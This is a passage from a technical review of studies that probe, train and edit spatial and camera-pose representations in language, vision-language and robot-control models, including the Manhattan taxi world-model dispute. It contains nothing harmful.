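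Evidence about larger grids comes mostly from what models output. The GPT-2 model trained on random walks, which had seen only four-by-four grids, predicted the next step correctly 98.3% of the time on five-by-five ones. This is less impressive if the score counts only the direction, because a random direction is open about 80% of the time. The first shortest-path model solved 3.6% of paths from one edge of the larger grid to the other, and failed completely when the context was longer or shorter than in training. The shortest-path model with extra random walks got 42.2% of paths right on five-by-five grids and 17.4% on six-by-six. These results agree with the readouts, since the model with the cleanest map generalised best, but none of these studies trained a head on small grids and tested it on larger ones. The heads for GPT-OSS-20B covered five grid sizes, all of them in the training data.

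### Other text formats and other tasks

*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) tested whether a head trained on one way of describing a grid also works on another. Llama-3.1-8B had to guide an agent to a goal on a five-by-five grid, and the prompt gave both positions in one of six formats. Two formats used coordinates, two were grids of symbols or words, and two were prose descriptions. Linear heads predicted whether each of the 25 cells held the agent and whether it held the goal.

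Heads did better than chance at every layer when Martorell tested them on the format they had trained on. They mostly failed on other formats, and some scores were so low that the chart cuts off at an $R^2$ of −15. They did less badly when the other format was of the same kind, such as a second way of writing coordinates. In the last layer, heads always scored second best on the other format of the same kind, but they scored significantly better than on shuffled data only on their own format.

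The formats may encode position along the same directions even with an $R^2$ of −15. The true values are 1 for one cell in 25 and 0 for the others, so they vary very little, and a typical error of about 0.8 is enough to produce that score. Changing the format could cause such an error by shifting all the hidden states by the same amount, because a linear head turns a constant shift in its input into a constant error in its output. Subtracting each format's average hidden state before applying the head would test this, and it requires no position labels from the new format.

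Martorell also looked for single entries of the hidden states that varied with position in all six formats. No entry corresponded to one particular cell in every format, but 448 entries varied with the agent's $x$ coordinate and 258 with $y$, well above the number expected by chance. The model seems to rely little on these entries, since it reached the goal in 62% of trials with them silenced, compared with 59% when intact.

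Transfer between tasks looks weak too. An and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features related to space, but only 12% to 18% of them overlapped between their three tasks. In Martorell's study, the entries that varied with position were no more active than usual on unrelated questions about space. A different set of 286 entries, which indicated whether a move would bring the agent closer to the goal, was somewhat more active on these questions. The more direct test would be to train a head on one task and apply it to another, which neither study did.

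### Which figures can be compared

The scores in these studies range from zero to nearly perfect, but they mostly measure different things.

| Study | Trained on the task? | Text states the position? | Turns to add up? | Main readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, random walks | yes | no | no | linear, $R^2$ 0.93 |
| Ventura and colleagues | yes | no | no | linear, one of six positions, perfect in first layer |
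| GPT-OSS-20B study | no | yes | no | cells correct: linear 39.1%, two-layer 75.7% |
| Martorell | no | yes | no | linear, works mainly within one format |
| An and colleagues, relations and positions | no | no | no | linear, $R^2$ 0.37 and 0.40 |
| An and colleagues, headings | no | no | yes | linear, $R^2$ about 0 |
| Yang and colleagues | no | no | yes | linear, latest turn over 99%, orientation much lower |

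The GPT-2 model was trained only on a million grids of one size, and its task has little in common with Qwen2.5-7B's. Their respective results of 0.93 and 0.40 therefore don't show that small GPT-2 models understand space better. The 75.7% for GPT-OSS-20B isn't comparable to either number, because it is a share of correctly labelled cells, most of which are walls or open floor, on a grid that the prompt displays in full.

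Comparisons within a study are safer, but they can still be unfair. An and colleagues used the same task generator for every language, so the lower scores for relations in Chinese and Arabic probably reflect language. Yang and colleagues read the latest turn and the orientation from the same hidden states with the same kind of head, so the gap between the two scores is good evidence after allowing for the 51% baseline. Their claim that training on images helps is less secure. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did better with image training (48.7% against 41.9%), but the 32-billion-parameter version did worse (59.8% against 72.8%).

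The choice of which token's hidden state to read matters as much as the choice of model. A hidden state at the end of a prompt, after a question or after written reasoning serves a different purpose from one in the middle of a story. If pretrained models work out the situation a text describes only when the text requires it, as the study of boxes suggests, the prediction head could score low at every line break even when the model answers correctly at the end.

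The results in the last two rows of the table do support each other. They use different datasets and scoring methods, but in both, models of about 7 billion parameters had to add up turns without writing anything down, and both the readouts and the answers were poor. All the high scores for position come from tasks with no turns to add up. The nearest to an exception is Jin and Rinard's robot, whose programs contained turns, but the language model in that study was trained from scratch on such programs, and the head could do some of the tracking itself.

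## Heads on models that take images and video

In a video, no sentence states the moves, so a model has to infer them from how the picture changes. If a camera with focal length $f$ moves sideways by a distance $t$, a point straight ahead at depth $Z$ shifts across the image by

$$\frac{f\,t}{Z}$$

If the camera instead turns by a small angle $\theta$, the point shifts by about $f\theta$, whatever its depth. Moving the camera shifts near points more than far ones, and a network can use this difference to tell a change of position from a change of heading. Doubling both the distance moved $t$ and the depth $Z$ leaves the image the same, so a network needs something of familiar size, such as a door, to tell whether the camera moved one metre or two.

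When the input is video, the information a head reads may also come from the vision encoder rather than the language model. A vision-language model places this encoder in front of a language model. The encoder, itself a deep network, cuts each image into patches and turns every patch into a vector. A small projector converts these vectors to the size the language model uses, and the language model processes them as visual tokens alongside the text. In a text-only model, the input vector for "turn" comes from a lookup table and contains nothing about the route. Visual tokens have already passed through the encoder's many layers, so they may contain the geometry before the language model processes them. This makes a head trained on the input vectors a much harder baseline to beat.

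### A geometry head at every depth

Ayanthi, Priyasad and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Geometry, Not Tokens*, ran this baseline on two small frozen models, Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B. Each model received an instruction and a picture of a robot's surroundings. One head predicted the path of the robot's gripper as up to four points in the image, and another predicted a box around the part to grasp. Both outputs are positions in a flat image rather than camera poses, but the study tested the same head on every layer of the language model and on the visual tokens that enter it.

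The head uses the hidden state of the last text token, which can carry information from both the picture and the instruction, to attend over the visual tokens. It has about four million parameters, and the researchers trained it on 6,370 images for the path task. They scored paths by the discrete Fréchet distance, which is roughly the largest gap between two paths as you trace both in order. Coordinates run from 0 to 1, and lower scores are better.

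| Source of the path | Qwen2-VL-2B | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the coordinates as text | 0.798 | 0.777 |
| Same, after fine-tuning on the task | 0.752 | 0.695 |
| Head on the visual tokens, before the language model | 0.265 | 0.293 |
| Head on the best layer | 0.251 | 0.225 |
| Head on the last layer | 0.289 | 0.225 |

The head beat the models' own text at every layer, and Ayanthi and colleagues conclude that writing coordinates out token by token is the main bottleneck. The third row shows that the head achieves 97% of the total improvement for Qwen2-VL and 88% for LLaVA-OneVision before the language model has computed anything. The rest may be partly luck, since the researchers appear to have chosen the best layer by its score on the same benchmark. For Qwen2-VL's grasping boxes, where higher scores are better, the head scored 11.96 before the language model, 12.37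 at the best layer and 7.97 at the last layer. The vision encoder supplies most of the geometry that the head can read, and the later layers of the language model can make it harder to read.

The head on the visual tokens may not have had access to the instruction. Before the first layer, the vector of the last text token contains nothing about the words before it. If the head started from that vector, as it did elsewhere, it predicted the path from the picture alone.

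The large gap between the heads and the models' own text should also be compared with a constant guess. The training loss included extra penalties for errors at the first and last points of the path. Without them, the head's predictions for Qwen2-VL collapsed towards one average path in the middle of the image, yet it still scored 0.322. So a head that draws nearly the same path for every picture gets 87% of the improvement over the model's text. The text coordinates clustered at the edges of the image, which suggests that the model is bad at writing coordinates in this format. The much smaller drop from 0.322 to 0.251 with the penalties is better evidence that the head reads something specific to each picture.

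### Camera pose and objects out of view

Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, came closer to the SLAM problem. They trained heads on ten frozen visual models, using videos filmed while moving through rooms, and tested the heads on 69 scenes not used in training. Each model received the first 8, 12, 16 or 24 frames of a video. One head predicted the camera's pose. Another was trained to point to an object that had been visible earlier but was now out of view. They specified the object by giving this head the model's features for it, averaged over frames in which it was visible.

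The pose score in the table is the share of poses within a given error limit, averaged over limits up to 30°, so higher is better. For the unseen object, a random direction would be off by 90° on average.

| Model | Kind | Camera pose | Error in direction to unseen object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast3R | 3D reconstruction | 0.387 | 32.8° |
| VideoMAE | video encoder | 0.203 | 36.5° |
| V-JEPA2 | video encoder | 0.185 | 45.3° |
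| Wan2.1 | video generator | 0.065 | 62.4° |
| DINOv2 | image encoder | 0.041 | 65.4° |
| Qwen2.5-VL | vision-language | 0.027 | 68.6° |

Fast3R's lead is hard to interpret because its developers trained it to recover camera poses and some of the test scenes were in its training data. The last row doesn't measure a language model, because Yin and colleagues read Qwen2.5-VL at the output of its vision encoder, before the language model begins. Neither that encoder nor DINOv2 relates one frame to another, so the head had to compare the frames itself. DINOv2's features were almost as good as Fast3R's for reading the depth of the visible scene, so a model can represent each view well without making the camera's movement easy to read.

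Models with better pose readouts also tended to locate unseen objects better. The rank correlation was 0.76 across the ten models, compared with at most 0.43 for the three measures of how well a head could read the visible scene. The correlation makes sense because an object's direction from the camera depends on the camera's pose. But the models also differ in architecture and training data, so the correlation doesn't show that the object heads relied on pose.

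A small error doesn't show that a model remembers where the object was. For four of the models, the researchers removed parts of the video features while still giving the head its description of the object. With VideoMAE, keeping only the last frame raised the error by 2.1°, and removing all the video features raised it by 6.1°. Neither increase was statistically distinguishable from zero. The head may have learned where objects usually are once they leave the view, or the description may have included the object's surroundings. The evidence of memory is stronger for V-JEPA2 and Wan, where removing either the history or all the video features raised the error by 10° to 14°. Shuffling the earlier frames' features changed the error by less than 1° for all four models. The models had already processed the frames in order, so this shows only that the heads did not need the features in order.

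The ranking also depends on the layer and the length of the video. V-JEPA2 had an error of 28.8° at an earlier layer with 8 frames, slightly below VideoMAE's best result of 29.4°. VideoMAE's error rose from 29.6° with 8 frames to 54.8° with 24, and all eight models compared in this way got worse. A longer clip also ends in a different place, so forgetting isn't the only possible cause.

V-JEPA2 can predict its own features for future frames, so a head can be tested on predicted scenes as well as real ones. A head trained to read depth from real frames had an average error of 0.182 on real frames and 0.246 on predicted ones, slightly worse than the 0.241 from always guessing the typical layout of a room. A new head trained on the predictions reached 0.223, so they still contained some of the geometry, but in a form that the original head could not read.

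### Changes of state in OpenVLA

The heads on the robot-control model OpenVLA predict how the scene will change while the robot acts. Molinari and colleagues defined the target as

$$\Delta_t = e_{t+K} - e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the average of the model's input vectors for the image at step $t$, and $K$ is the number of steps ahead. They used 400 episodes of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 66,931 steps in total, and read the hidden states at four depths. On new data, the best heads had an $R^2$ of 0.09 to 0.18 one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 thirty steps ahead, depending on the set of tasks.

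It may seem odd that the distant future is easier to predict. Molinari and colleagues explain that noise dominates the small changes between neighbouring steps. There is also a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose that scenes far apart in time are unrelated, and that each varies by $\sigma^2$ around the same average. The change still contains $-e_t$, which the head can read from the present, so only $e_{t+K}$ remains unpredictable:

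$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = 0.5$$

A head can therefore reach an $R^2$ of 0.5 at a long horizon without any foresight. Heads on the input vectors get the same benefit, so comparison with this embedding baseline matters more here than the raw score. The best heads with access to hidden states always beat the baseline, but in 12 of the 16 comparisons the winning head had also received the input vectors.

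The hidden states therefore contain information that the picture lacks, but that information may be the robot's next action. OpenVLA chooses that action, and knowing that the arm will move left is enough to predict part of the change. A pose head that predicts the change between two stops has the same weakness, because it can succeed by reading the latest instruction. The hidden states' advantage over the input vectors does depend on training, since the input vectors sometimes gave better predictions in an early version of OpenVLA. The data was also split by time rather than by scene, so the heads' training data may have included the test scenes.

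### What joint training changes

In all these studies the model's weights stayed fixed. In joint training, the error of a linear head $\hat{y}=Wh+b$ also reaches the model's weights $\theta$, through the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat{y}}\;W\;\frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta}$$

Each training step changes $\theta$ so that the next hidden state $h$ gives a better pose when multiplied by $W$. After enough steps, the hidden states can contain poses even if they had none at the start. Training had a similar effect in the foraging networks described earlier, whose positions stopped being readable when the researchers dropped the penalty on position errors.

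Accurate pose predictions after joint training therefore show that the model can learn to encode poses. Training the same head on a frozen copy of the starting model and comparing the errors would show what the model encoded before joint training. A gain on another task, such as answering questions or following instructions, suggests that learning poses changed something the rest of the model can use, because the head was not trained on that task. This holds only if the extra training would not have produced the same gain without the poses.

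### Cambrian-P

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cambrian-P*, added a pose head to a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about videos. They insert an extra token, called a pose token, after the visual tokens of each frame, so that it can draw on the whole of that frame and every earlier one. Its input vector is learned and has two versions, one for the first frame and one for all the others. The model needs this distinction because the first frame's camera serves as the origin.

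The language model processes the whole sequence as usual. A linear projector then takes the pose token's hidden state from the last layer and resizes it for the pose head. The head has four attention layers, so it can compare frames itself, and a final linear layer. Its design comes from VGGT, a specialist network that recovers camera poses and depth from images. For each frame it outputs nine numbers: three for position $p$, four for rotation $q$ and two for the camera's field of view $v$. The loss is

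$$L_{\text{pose}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{w_p}{\bar d}\,\|s\,\hat p_i-p_i\|_1+w_q\,\|\hat q_i-q_i\|_1+w_v\,\|\hat v_i-v_i\|_1\right)$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute differences and the $w$ terms are fixed weights. Dividing by $\bar d$, the average distance between neighbouring camera positions, stops long outdoor drives from dominating. The factor $s$ is 1 for videos with a known scale. For the others, it rescales the predicted route to fit the true one, and the training treats it as a constant. Otherwise the model could shrink every predicted position towards zero and let $s$ make up the difference. The rotation code is a quaternion with a fixed sign, which still jumps when the camera has turned halfway round from its first direction.

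The total loss is the ordinary loss on the answer text plus 0.2 times the pose loss. Training on this loss updates the weights of the language model and, more slowly, those of the vision encoder.

Simply adding the pose loss worked poorly. Question-answering models usually sample frames at fixed intervals, so each video always comes with the same poses, which the model can memorise. Yang and colleagues therefore mixed in samples that trained only pose prediction, with random starting points, varied spacing and altered colours. They also shifted the frames slightly in the question-answering samples. Adding the pose-only samples reduced the trajectory error on ScanNet, a collection of indoor videos, from 0.259 to 0.141 metres.

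A version of Cambrian-P trained on more pose data reduced the error to 0.078 metres, measured after alignment by shift, rotation and scale. The best earlier system that processes frames as they arrive had an error of 0.096 metres. Networks that see the whole video at once still have much lower errors, down to 0.031 metres. On two other benchmarks, a specialist network called CUT3R was slightly more accurate than Cambrian-P.

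The main question-answering result is on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about distances, directions and routes in indoor videos. Cambrian-P scored 73.7, against 69.2 for its counterpart without poses. That gap probably overstates the effect of poses, since a version without them scored 71.2 when it used 128 frames, as Cambrian-P did. On a separate benchmark, accuracy on questions about which way the camera moved rose from 67.7% to 87.7%, which is expected after training on camera motion. Scores also rose on eight benchmarks outside the training data, including general ones.

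The researchers then varied the extra training signal, with 32 frames per video:

| Extra training signal | VSI-Bench | ScanNet trajectory error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | |
| Position, rotation and field of view | 72.0 | 0.141 |
| Position only | 70.7 | 0.205 |
| Rotation only | 69.7 | 0.287 |
| Field of view only | 69.4 | 0.408 |
| Depth of each pixel only | 69.4 | 0.371 |

Training on the field of view alone gave 2.1 of the 4.7 points, although the field of view describes the lens, not where the camera is. Training without poses for twice as many steps also raised the score to 69.3. So somewhat less than half of the gain may have little to do with poses. The remaining 2.6 points or so are better evidence that learning positions and directions helps with spatial questions.

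Removing the pose tokens when the model answers questions leaves the VSI-Bench score at 72.0, so the model doesn't use its predicted poses to answer. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to better representations learned during training. More accurate poses don't always lead to better answers. When they increased the pose-only training from 1,000 to 20,000 steps, the ScanNet error fell from 0.145 to 0.077 metres, but the VSI-Bench score also fell, from 71.6 to 69.3. A model trained for 2,000 steps on poses alone predicted them reasonably well (0.163 metres) but scored 25.2 on VSI-Bench, below the 35.7 of the model it started from.

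Yang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of what the model contributed before joint training. They started joint training from three successive checkpoints of the underlying model, each with more training on images and video. The resulting ScanNet errors were 0.130, 0.105 and 0.094 metres. Earlier training on video evidently made poses easier to learn, but the model may have held useful visual features and no poses before joint training.

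### A camera token taught by another network

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Learning Geometric Representations from Videos for Spatial Intelligent Multimodal Large Language Models*, use a similar design. They add one learned camera token after each frame's visual tokens and train a small head on that token's last hidden state to output the same nine numbers. Their labels come from VGGT, so the method works on videos without measured camera paths, but the loss also rewards copying VGGT's mistakes. Other losses train the model to predict depth and real-world scale and to imitate VGGT's internal features. They discard all these heads after training.

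On a two-billion-parameter model, the camera loss alone raised the VSI-Bench score from 56.7 to 59.8. Scores rose most on questions about room size (48.8 to 60.5), followed by relative direction (57.7 to 66.9), but fell on relative distance (60.2 to 56.1). Using all the losses together raised the overall score to 62.1. The depth loss alone helped about as much as the camera loss (59.7), whereas in Cambrian-P it was clearly worse. The two studies differ in their models, labels and number of frames, so it is too early to say that pose is generally the better training signal.

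The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the gain must come from how the rest of the model learned to use the visual features, not from better features. This doesn't contradict the result from the frozen geometry heads, because a vision encoder can supply geometry that the language model does not yet use well. Wang and Huang do not report pose errors, so we can't tell whether the model learned accurate poses or only became more sensitive to camera motion.

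### PoseVLN

In *PoseVLN*, the pose is also an input. The system follows written instructions through simulated houses, using a single camera. It chooses four actions at a time, and a head predicts the change of pose over those four actions. A fixed formula adds this change to the current pose:

$$\hat P_{t+4}=\hat P_t\,\Delta\hat P_t$$

The system then stores the new pose with the next image and gives both to the model for later decisions. The head makes its prediction before the robot moves, from the same representation the model uses to choose the actions, so the prediction may largely reflect the plan.

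In houses that the system had not trained on, the success rates were:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Trained on actions only | 57.0% |
| Pose losses added, but no poses as input | 57.5% |
| Full system | 64.6% |
| Full system, poses hidden during the test | 62.9% |
| Full system, poses computed from the commanded moves | 63.2% |

The second row is closest to ordinary joint training, and there the pose losses added only half a point. The larger improvement came when the model also received poses as input during training. Most of that improvement remained when the researchers hid the poses during the test. Cambrian-P's results similarly depend little on its own pose tokens.

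The last row is a useful baseline because it needs no head. Adding up the commanded moves gives the exact pose unless the robot collides with something. Commanded moves did slightly better than learned poses in tasks without collisions (69.5% against 68.2%) and much worse in tasks with more than ten collisions (12.3% against 23.5%). *PoseVLN* takes this as support for the learned poses, but it grouped the tasks by how often the robot collided when using commanded moves. The groups with many collisions therefore contain the runs in which commanded moves had gone badly, and almost any alternative would look better there.

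The pose head showed a similar collapse towards the average. About a quarter of the training segments were pure turns, and with the ordinary pose loss the predicted movements were 79% too short. Adding a penalty for predicting too little movement in the right direction cut the shortfall to 9%.

Errors still build up, because the system never corrects its pose estimate when it returns to a familiar place. In the 20% of episodes with the smallest trajectory errors, the average error was 0.33 metres and 71.2% succeeded. In the 20% with the largest, the average error was 8.1 metres and 45.0% succeeded. Bad pose estimates may have caused some of those failures, but a confusing house could cause both a bad estimate and a wrong turn. The robot still reached its goal in almost half of the worst cases, which suggests that it often navigated by what it saw, regardless of its estimated position.

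## Testing whether the model uses what the head reads

A head gives the same coordinates whether or not the model uses them. To test whether the model's later layers use the coordinates, researchers change the position encoded in the hidden state, leave the text unchanged, and check whether the model then answers or moves as if the agent were somewhere else.

### Moving the walker to a false position

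At stop 2 of the walk past the fountain, the kiosk and the bench, the walker is at (3, 2) facing east. The fountain at (0, 3) is three steps behind and one to the left, so a model continuing "The fountain is" should choose "behind". From (0, 2), facing the same way, the fountain would be directly to the left. The experimenter edits the hidden state so that the head outputs (0, 2), then checks whether the model now continues with "left". The false position has to change the right answer, so (4, 2) would be unsuitable because the fountain is still mostly behind the walker from there.

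For a linear head, the smallest edit that works is

$$h' = h + W^{+}(y^{*} - Wh), \qquad W^{+} = W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}$$

Here $y^{*}$ is the false position minus the head's constant $b$, because the head adds $b$ back when it computes its output. The pseudoinverse $W^{+}$ turns a desired change in the output into a change in the hidden state. Multiplying $h'$ by $W$ gives $Wh + (y^{*} - Wh) = y^{*}$. This is the shortest edit that gives that output. Any other differs from it by a vector that $W$ maps to zero. Such a vector is at right angles to every row of $W$, and the edit is a combination of those rows, so adding the vector makes the edit longer.

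If the head also reads the heading, $y^{*}$ should include the walker's true heading, or the edit may change the walker's heading as well as their position. If the head was trained on standardised hidden states, the experimenter has to divide each column of $W$ by the standard deviation of the matching entry, and adjust $b$, before using the formula.

### Random edits and copied states

Any large enough change to a hidden state can change an answer, so the edit needs controls. The usual control, adding a random vector of the same length as the edit, is weak because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions barely overlaps with anything the model uses. A stronger control is to edit towards several false positions. With the walker still facing east, edits to (0, 2), (0, 5) and (−3, 3) should make the model answer that the fountain is on the left, on the right and straight ahead,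 respectively. A general disturbance would not produce the matching answer each time.

Answers that don't depend on the position, such as which landmark came first, should stay the same after the edit. Edits often fail this check. *Say What You Know* (Wei, Kong and colleagues, 2026) applied the same steering to every example in a vision-language model, and about 18% of the model's correct answers became wrong.

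Another method is to copy a hidden state from a different route. A walker who goes forward 2 and turns right is at (0, 2) facing east, so the experimenter can replace the hidden state at stop 2 with the one from the end of that story. The model actually produces the copied state, whereas it may not produce an edited one. But the copied state also carries everything else about the other story, including its last words. As a control, the experimenter can copy a state from a different route that ends in the same pose as stop 2. "Turn right, forward 3, turn left, forward 2, turn right" also ends at (3, 2) facing east, so copying its final state should leave the answer at "behind". If the answer changes, something other than the pose is responsible.

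### What a failed edit shows

If the model answers "behind" even after the edit, the result shows only that this edit, at this layer and token, did not change this answer. The model may still use the walker's position.

One reason is that the direction a head reads may differ from the direction in which the hidden state changes when the walker moves. Suppose a hidden state has two entries, $h_1 = x + n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $x$ is the walker's position along a street and $n$ is unrelated activity. The best head is $h_1 - h_2$, which cancels $n$ and leaves $x$. The smallest edit that raises its output by 1 adds a half to $h_1$ and subtracts a half from $h_2$. When the walker moves by 1, however, $h_1$ rises by 1 and $h_2$ stays the same. If later layers read only $h_1$, the edit has half the effect of a real move. If $h_2$ held only a tenth of $n$, the best head would be $h_1 - 10h_2$, and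 the smallest edit would change $h_1$ by about 0.01, so the model would hardly respond even though the head's output rose by 1.

Subtracting the average hidden state at one place from the average at another avoids this problem, because it gives the direction in which the states actually differ. Here, that direction is a change in $h_1$ alone. But the subtraction also captures anything else that tends to differ between the two places.

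An edit can also fail because the information is also available elsewhere. At later tokens, the model can attend to the hidden states of earlier moves, or to the words themselves, and recompute the true position. The edit may also come too late, after the layers that would have used it. Copying the whole hidden state helps distinguish these cases. If the copy changes the answer but the edit along the head's directions doesn't, the edit missed something in that state that matters. If neither changes the answer, the model probably gets the answer from other tokens.

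Successful edits can also mislead, because a very large one may push the hidden state far outside its normal range and produce behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use. Edits to the board in Othello-GPT and to relation words in one-sentence scenes changed the output as intended, but neither involved a route.

### The Manhattan taxi dispute

The fullest test of a route map comes from a disagreement about a model trained on taxi rides. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on rides through Manhattan (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). Each ride consisted of a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass moves such as "N, NW, E". The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some models on shortest paths, some on shortest paths computed after randomly changing the street lengths, and some on random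 walks.

Nearly all of these models' top-ranked moves were legal, but Vafa and colleagues argue that this is a poor test of a map. In a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full, a player who picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time without keeping track of the board. They therefore tested longer continuations. Their compression test takes two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the model recognizes the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. They also forced detours by replacing 75% of the model's moves with its lowest-ranked legal move.

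| Training rides | Linear head finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid rides with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 51% |

Finally, Vafa and colleagues rebuilt a street map from the rides that each model generated. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. To check whether a few errors could explain this, they mislabelled moves in correct rides at the model's error rate. The map rebuilt from those rides was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering Manhattan's street map.

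In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's hidden states and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They averaged the hidden states at each intersection and subtracted the overall average, which gave one vector per intersection. At layer 18, matching a new hidden state to the nearest average identified the taxi's intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

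They then moved the taxi. They chose two intersections, $X$ and $T$, that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. With the taxi at $X$, they edited the hidden state at layer 11:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

where $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the vectors for the two intersections. In 93.0% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that leads from $T$ to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8.0% of cases when the researchers used vectors for random intersections. They had picked the layer and the factor of 1.5 on these same cases, but the result held up in all 24,877 cases that fitted the design, where the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of the intersections tested. Directions from a trained linear head succeeded in at most 59.0% of cases, so someone who had tried only those would have underestimated how much the model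 uses its position.

The model also represents how the intersections connect. Beckmann and colleagues added one intersection's vector to an otherwise averaged prompt, fed in a move, and ranked all 4,516 intersection vectors by how much more active each became. The correct next intersection came first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

The model chooses among legal moves using a pair of directions in its hidden state that encode the bearing from the taxi to its destination. Beckmann and colleagues call this pair a goal compass. When they set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi travelled that way, with a median error of 18°. When they removed it, over 99% of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached only 23% of distant destinations (18 to 32 moves away), down from 94%. Removing a random pair of directions had no such effect.

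This model can make an illegal move when it confuses the current intersection with another. The hidden state has 1,600 entries, but 90% of the variation among the intersection vectors fits into 244 dimensions, so the vectors overlap. If the signal for the true intersection weakens while other activity grows, a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model may choose a move that is legal only there. Most mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors. The model can then recover by using position information from its recent moves. When the researchers removed this information from all earlier moves of rides with 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they kept it for only the last six moves, accuracy was 91.7%.

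The signal weakens most when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such moments make up 0.1% of ordinary rides, but in a test like the one used to rebuild the map, they make up 5.4% of the rides and account for 57.4% of the illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 94 pairs of routes that failed the compression test. In every pair, both hidden states indicated the correct shared intersection, and the failures arose later, during the long continuations.

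### What each side has shown

The two groups mostly agree about the rides the models generate. By Vafa and colleagues' definition, a model recovers a map only if it allows exactly the right continuations from every situation, and the random-walk model fails that standard. The map inside the model could still be more coherent than the one they drew from its rides, and the edits are strong evidence that it is.

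The check with mislabelled moves also looks weaker now, because it spread the errors at random, while the model's real errors cluster in long rides and often come from confusing one intersection with another. A fairer check would start from a correct map and add errors like the model's.

Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds for the models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the ordinary shortest-path model and 17.1% in the noisy one, and moving the taxi worked about as rarely. Linear heads, however, found the current intersection over 90% of the time in both models. The trained heads may have picked up faint differences that have little effect on the routes these models generate, though the two groups also used different layers and amounts of training data.

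Interference probably doesn't explain all of the random-walk model's failures either. In 29% of the illegal moves, the strongest wrong intersection had almost no overlap with the true one, and Beckmann and colleagues treat these as a different kind of breakdown. They also tried strengthening the correct position, taken from the true map, after every move. The share of rides with only legal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, detour success from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so either a repair at one layer is not enough or something else is also wrong.

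The edits show that the model uses a map in the sense of a network, which includes the intersection the taxi is at, the legal moves there and where they lead. A linear head can also recover latitude and longitude from the intersection vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained copy. This is the best-looking coordinate readout in the study, but it has the least direct evidence of use, and Beckmann and colleagues do not show that the model uses these coordinates. The compass does suggest that the model uses some information about location.

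### Agents that move against their own values

The taxi model acts on its map most of the time. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a much wider gap between map and action in general-purpose language models. They had three models guide an agent across five-by-five grids with hidden obstacles. At each step the agent saw the four neighbouring cells, and the prompt listed every cell revealed so far. The models still often moved the agent back and forth between the same cells.

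One linear head used the hidden state of the prompt's last token to label each of the 25 cells as free, blocked or not yet revealed, and got about 96% to 98% of them right. Another linear head used the same hidden state to estimate the distance left to the goal after each possible move, counting unrevealed cells as free. The table compares the model's chosen move with the move that had the shortest estimated distance.

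| Model | Head gets whole map right | Head picks best move | Model picks best move | Model reaches goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 79.7% | 97.9% | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.2% | 99.7% | 62.3% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 79.0% | 98.2% | 64.2% | 58.1% |

The map readout is not very impressive because the prompt already lists the revealed cells, so the head only needs to retrieve them. The distances are harder because the best move sometimes leads around an obstacle. The head did well even where the Manhattan distance (steps across plus steps up, ignoring obstacles) gave the wrong answer. However, the head may do part of the route planning itself, so a small network trained on the listed cells would have been a more demanding comparison.

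Luo and colleagues then used the pseudoinverse edit to raise the decoded distance for the model's preferred move and lower it for the head's preferred move. The edit had little effect on the model's choices at any layer. Scaling it up to match the length of a more successful edit helped at some layers but not consistently.

For the more successful edit, they ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked or free. They recorded the change in the hidden state, $\Delta h$, and the change in the four decoded distances, $\Delta v$, and fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts one from the other by minimising

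$$\sum_i \|\Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i\|^2 + \lambda\|B\|^2$$

To change the distances by $\delta v$, the researchers added $B\,\delta v$ to the hidden state. Like the difference between averages in the taxi study, this moves the state in the direction in which it naturally changes. The addition shifted the models' preferences more reliably in the later layers. Shuffling the pairs before fitting $B$ mostly removed the effect.

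With these edits applied during the task, the smaller Qwen model reached 30 goals on 100 test maps, up from 14. The other two models improved from 58 to 64 and from 59 to 68, which could partly be chance. The results show that the first null result came from a poor choice of direction. They don't quite show that the models encode distances without using them, because blocking a cell changes more than the distances. The edit may work by conveying that a particular way is blocked.

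### Geometry that the models can't put into words

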